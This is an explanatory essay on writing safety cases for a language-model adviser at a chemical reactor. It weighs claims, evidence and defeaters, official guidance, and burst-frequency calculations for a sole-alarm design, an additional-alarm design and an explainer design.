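Scenario tests, filters and simulator sessions each provide evidence about one part of the reactor. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Under this approach, regulators set goals and developers have to show how a system meets them. This suits a technology that does not yet have an agreed list of required techniques.

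A written safety case proves little by itself. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that it can become a paper exercise, a problem that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Critics also point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. At the reactor, writing the case helps because the team has to state which claim each test supports, so a reviewer can find any unsupported step.

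### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model fails on less than 5% of dangerous pressure rises". Evidence is an established fact, such as a record of 59 passed tests. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, here the formula for tests without a failure.

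A defeater is a doubt that would break this connection between the evidence and the claim. For example, if someone discovers that the test scenarios include too few pump failures, the model's record of passing 59 tests no longer supports the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that the steps of an argument be deductive, so that the claim must be true if its supporting statements are true. The test record alone does not meet this standard. The team also has to show that the scenarios represent the plant's future pressure rises, that the outcomes are independent, that the graders recognise dangerous errors, and that nobody has changed the model since the tests. Even then, the claim has to include the 95% confidence level.

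The team may also be wrong about these extra statements. If it is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% chances of error add up to 20% if no two of the statements can be false together. A report that quoted only the 95% from the test formula would leave out this added uncertainty.

### The claims for the reactor

The top claim for the reactor could be that, with the adviser in use, the vessel bursts no more than once in 10,000 years. Habli and colleagues propose a pattern in which the system must be sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, inside and outside its defined operating context. The claim must therefore cover start-ups and later versions of the model. The table divides the top claim into four supporting claims.

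| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's protection stops enough dangerous rises | Trip tests, and joint tests of the alert and operator if the plant relies on them | The operator and the trip use the same feed valve |
| Advice causes few enough new rises | Verification of the filter, operating records | Nobody investigates whether advice caused a rise |
| The adviser does not weaken other protection | Separation tests, operators' response times to conventional alarms | Operators wait for the text before they act |
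| The other three claims remain true | Version control, repeated tests, monitoring | The plant changes its feed mixture without reviewing the model |

All four depend on a complete hazard analysis. For such points, Habli and colleagues add a separate confidence argument explaining how the team generated, reviewed and updated its hazardous scenarios.

Lee and colleagues give three reasons why the classical approach is not enough for generative models. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, evaluators often have no settled correct answer, and a supplier can update the model outside the owner's control. The reactor team can avoid uncontrolled updates by running a frozen copy, and can reduce the evaluation problem by using fixed fields. It can do much less about the late discovery of what the model can do, because further tests may always reveal unexpected behaviour.

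Published examples are of limited help. The case study by Lee and colleagues is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, where a mistake could be unfair or expensive but would not cause a physical accident. Safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models mostly address whether someone could misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, and consider it apart from any particular deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that draws on safety engineering, says that these models fit the basic definition of a safety-critical system in deployments where a failure could kill someone or cause major damage. By that definition, the same model can be safety-critical as the reactor's only alarm but not when used for routine office writing.

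### No safety claim on a language model

Engineers should rely on a component for safety only if they have good reason to expect it to behave correctly in untested situations. The trip's design provides this reason. Shift notes cannot affect a circuit that compares the pressure with 12 bar, so engineers who have tested the circuit do not need to retest it with every possible note. The language model, however, reads the notes, and nobody can explain from its parameters why the next one will not cause an error. More tests would add examples of correct behaviour but would not provide that explanation.

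ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. If a known scientific relationship connects a model's inputs with its outputs, the model can be transparent and sufficiently complete, and developers can demonstrate that it is compatible with functional-safety requirements. Without such a relationship, compatibility is hard to demonstrate.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the clearest official advice. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where operational technology (OT) means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. One reason they give is that an invented answer would give operators incorrect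 information to base decisions on, so they had advice in mind as well as automatic control.

The advice is voluntary, and "make safety decisions" is open to interpretation. The same CISA document lists recommendations to operators among the possible uses of AI in supervising a site, although it places language models mostly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Using a model as the reactor's sole alarm would go against the advice, because the model would determine whether the operator heard about a pressure rise at all. It is less clear whether the advice rules out using a model to explain an alarm that has already sounded.

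Some safety engineers are equally doubtful about neural networks in general. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew working on the third edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to fulfil Part 3. He added that many of them were working on ISO/IEC 22440, which will detail how critical systems may use "encapsulated" networks. This suggests that they reject certifying a network as ordinary software but don't reject every use of one. However, this is one engineer's account, and the discussion concerned programs written by language models, not alerts.

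The main objection is that plants already rely on people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. If an operator can receive credit for stopping nine out of ten dangerous rises, an unexplained model that passes the same tests should seemingly receive the same credit. But engineers have studied human error for decades and know many of the conditions that make it more likely, while suppliers replace language models before anyone can build a comparable record. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a model than for an operator, but it doesn't show that a model could never have enough evidence to meet even a modest target.

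### No credit and no harm

A plant can also use the model without relying on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that designers should minimise the trust they place in AI. In classical assurance, engineers need to understand almost everything about how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend surrounding the AI with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes, and giving it no credit in the assurance argument. They also apply a condition called innocuity, under which any part of the system that the requirements do not call for must do no unacceptable harm. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), urges engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" and criticises the shift towards "safe AI".

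Under this approach, the reactor's safety claims depend on the trip, the relief valve, the conventional alarm and a filter, all of which engineers know how to assess. If these guards can protect the reactor whatever the model advises, the plant can replace the model without rebuilding the safety argument, and the supplier's secrecy about its training data matters much less.

"No harm" is itself a safety claim. In the hazard analysis, bad advice created enough new demands to raise the burst frequency from 0.001 to 0.0013 a year, and those demands would remain even if the safety case took no credit for good alerts. Besides false alarms and over-reliance, CISA warns that operators can lose the skills they would need if the AI became unavailable.

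Defenders of this approach can reply that a plant does not need a harmless adviser if its protection has some margin. Suppose the reactor has a usable relief valve, and that the conventional alarm and the operator fail on one dangerous rise in ten. The original rises then cause

0.1 demands a year × 0.1 (alarm and operator fail) × 0.01 (trip fails) × 0.1 (relief valve fails) = 0.00001 bursts a year.

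If advice causes *x* additional rises a year and the operator stops none of them, these rises add *x* × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001*x* bursts a year. The total stays within the target of 0.0001 a year as long as *x* is at most 0.09, or about one rise caused by advice every eleven years.

The margin depends on the plant. If the relief valve is unusable, and the alarm and operator fail on 5% of the original rises, the limit falls to 0.005 caused rises a year, which is 18 times stricter. If there is no conventional alarm, and the trip and relief valve only just meet the target, there is no margin. A safety case that takes no credit for the adviser can therefore succeed at one plant and fail at another, even if the advisers are identical.

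The limit of 0.09 is barely above 0.088, the lowest yearly failure rate that the 1997 IEC draft allows a team to claim for a control system it does not treat as safety-related. If the same rule applies to advice, the total burst rate is 0.00001 + 0.000088 = 0.000098 a year, which only just meets the target. But if operators begin to rely on the model and fail to respond to the conventional alarm on 20% of rises instead of 10%, the total becomes 0.000108, which is above the target even though the advice has caused no more rises than before. A designer who claims no safety benefit from the model therefore still needs evidence of how it affects operators' response to the alarm.

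### A modest claim at or below SIL 1

Giving the model no credit may also waste good evidence. The alert and operator at the reactor together need to stop nine in ten dangerous rises, a far lower reliability than that of a flight-control computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that statistically valid testing can support modest claims, and also consider systems in which another component can check the AI's output.

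Habli and colleagues give a similar target for a satellite's on-board neural network, which looks for wildfires and sends their locations to the ground. The network has to identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures, the same 5% allowance as the reactor model. The service also has to locate each fire to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of its start. Setting these requirements does not show that the network meets them, and a detector is easier to grade than a generated paragraph. The 95% also leaves out any fire that the satellite does not capture, much as the reactor adviser's record would leave out start-ups.

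The most defensible claim for the model covers only those rises that conventional equipment cannot handle. Suppose 20% of dangerous rises are so fast that a conventional alarm at 9 bar leaves the operator no time to respond. The alarm cannot then meet the 10% allowance, however good the operator is. The model might warn earlier, because it also reads the cooling flow and the notes. If the alarm and operator fail on 5% of the slower rises, the model and operator can fail on up to 30% of the fast ones:

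0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

Nine independent simulator runs without a failure would support the 30% limit at 95% confidence, but that limit would leave no room for rises caused by advice. With 29 such runs, the team could claim a 10% limit for the fast rises and an overall failure probability of 0.06, which would allow for 0.004 rises caused by advice a year in a plant without a usable relief valve.

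A sceptic can answer that the small number of runs hides the real problem. Engineers who know which signs come before a fast rise can usually write a conventional rule to detect them, while engineers who don't know the signs cannot tell whether nine simulated rises resemble real ones. The model's defenders can best reply by pointing to signs that appear only in the notes, such as three remarks in one week about a noisy pump. A conventional program cannot interpret these remarks, but engineers can recognise them in old logs and write realistic variations for the tests.

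That reply is convincing for a narrow group of events, provided the old logs contain enough of them. It is much less convincing for the claim that a model will handle whatever happens next. The usual doubts about input changes, repeated mistakes and grading also remain. A modest target reduces the number of tests required, but the team still needs equally good evidence that they represent the plant.

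### Less risk than present practice

Insisting on proof that a model meets a fixed target could leave the plant more dangerous than necessary if operators now miss dangerous rises that the model would help them catch. A safety case could instead argue that using the model reduces total risk compared with current practice. Lee and colleagues describe such comparisons as common for AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss comparing AI with human performance. In the satellite example, the rate of false alerts must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month.

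The comparison works only if the team correctly states whether the new system replaces the old one or runs beside it. If the new wildfire service replaces the old one and raises 52 false alerts a month, the emergency services receive no more false alerts than before. If it runs beside the old one, they could receive up to 104. Adding a model's alarm to the conventional one at the reactor causes the same problem. Even if the model raises fewer false alerts than the conventional alarm, it adds to what the operator has to deal with.

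Present practice may also be a poor baseline. Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used for comparison were never formally certified. In one version of the earlier calculation, the adviser reduced the frequency from 0.001 to 0.0007 bursts a year, which improved on present practice but was still seven times the plant's target. A cheap conventional alarm would have met the target of 0.0001 if the alarm and operator together had prevented nine bursts in ten.

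Total risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Habli and colleagues ask developers to show that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly, and to eliminate arrangements in which some people bear risk without receiving any benefit. Advisory software might prevent many small leaks that injure workers while slightly increasing the chance of a burst that kills neighbours. Total risk would be lower, but the neighbours could reasonably object.

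Supporters of the comparison can meet these objections by using the best practicable alternative as the baseline and keeping the absolute target as well. Measurement is still difficult, because bursts are too rare to compare two plants directly. The team has to compare something more frequent, such as failed responses in a simulator. Suppose operators fail on 5% of simulated rises with or without the adviser. The team would need about 235 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the adviser raises the failure rate by less than five percentage points. Testing against a fixed target of less than 10% failures with the adviser would need fewer than half as many runs in total.

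A fall in total risk is a good reason to develop an adviser for the reactor, but it does little to justify accepting one that misses the target. It is a stronger argument for acceptance where there is neither a fixed target nor a good conventional alternative, as on some hospital wards.

### The argument for three designs

The table applies these arguments to three designs for the reactor. Two of them, the sole alarm and the explainer, are for the plant without a usable relief valve, where meeting the target depends on an operator's response. The third, the additional alarm, is for the plant with a usable relief valve and a conventional alarm.

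| Design | Claim that the plant makes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sole alarm | The model and operator stop at least nine dangerous rises in ten, and advice causes almost none | Fails, because nothing detects a missing alert |
| Additional alarm | Advice causes at most 0.09 rises a year, and operators still respond to the conventional alarm | Could succeed, but the plant still owes evidence about caused rises and operators' responses |
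| Explainer | The text does not delay or prevent the response to the conventional alarm | Easiest to support, but the plant still owes evidence from simulators and operation |

If the model's alert is the only alarm, the safety case fails when the model writes nothing, because any program that detected the missing alert would itself be a second alarm. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they choose AI. A simple pressure alarm meets this need whenever pressure rises slowly enough for the operator to respond, so a reviewer would rightly ask why the plant had left it out.

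This safety case needs evidence about rises caused by advice, and one plant could not collect that evidence within its lifetime, so better test results alone would not make the case succeed. This could change if someone developed independent evidence about why a model raises an alert, comparable to an engineer's understanding of the trip. No such evidence is available for a general-purpose language model bought from a supplier.

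For the additional alarm, the main evidence still missing is how often advice causes a rise. To show at 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.09 a year, the team would need about 33 years of operation without such a rise. Ten similar plants could provide this in a little over three years if they used the same configuration and investigated the cause of every rise. They would have to run the adviser before that evidence existed, so they should begin with a filter that permits only a short list of safe actions. If engineers can verify the filter for every plant state, the team may not need the 33 years of operating evidence.

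The plants also need a rule for when to stop using the AI, and CISA recommends that owners set thresholds for returning to systems without it. If caused rises occurred at exactly the limit of 0.09 a year, one plant would have about a 24% chance of at least one in three years, but only a 3% chance of two or more. A first rise should therefore lead to an investigation, and a second would be strong evidence that the claim is false. CISA also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, which matters here because a rise at one plant weakens the safety case at the other nine.

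The explainer can do harm by talking the operator out of a response. Suppose the conventional alarm and operator fail on 5% of rises without the text. In 8% of rises the text wrongly dismisses the alarm, and half of the operators who would have responded believe it. The failure probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.088.

This is still below 10%, but advice could then cause only 0.0012 further rises a year, compared with 0.005 before.

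A small change to the design removes most of this problem. A conventional program can keep the explanation hidden until the flow meter shows that the operator has reduced the feed. Until then, the screen should show the fixed message. The explanation cannot prevent a response that has already happened, so this step of the argument no longer depends on the model's accuracy. The program should also decide when the operator may restore the feed, because a reassuring explanation could otherwise lead to a second pressure rise.

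Habit can still weaken the protection, because an operator who has seen twenty explanations blaming harmless causes may respond more slowly to the next alarm, even though its explanation is still hidden. The plant can check for this by recording the time between each alarm at 9 bar and the reduction in feed. If the alarm sounds twenty times a year, mostly for rises that would never have become dangerous, the plant will have 59 responses in about three years. These records would let the plant notice slowing responses before a dangerous rise occurred. The simulator sessions remain necessary because operators may behave differently in an emergency.
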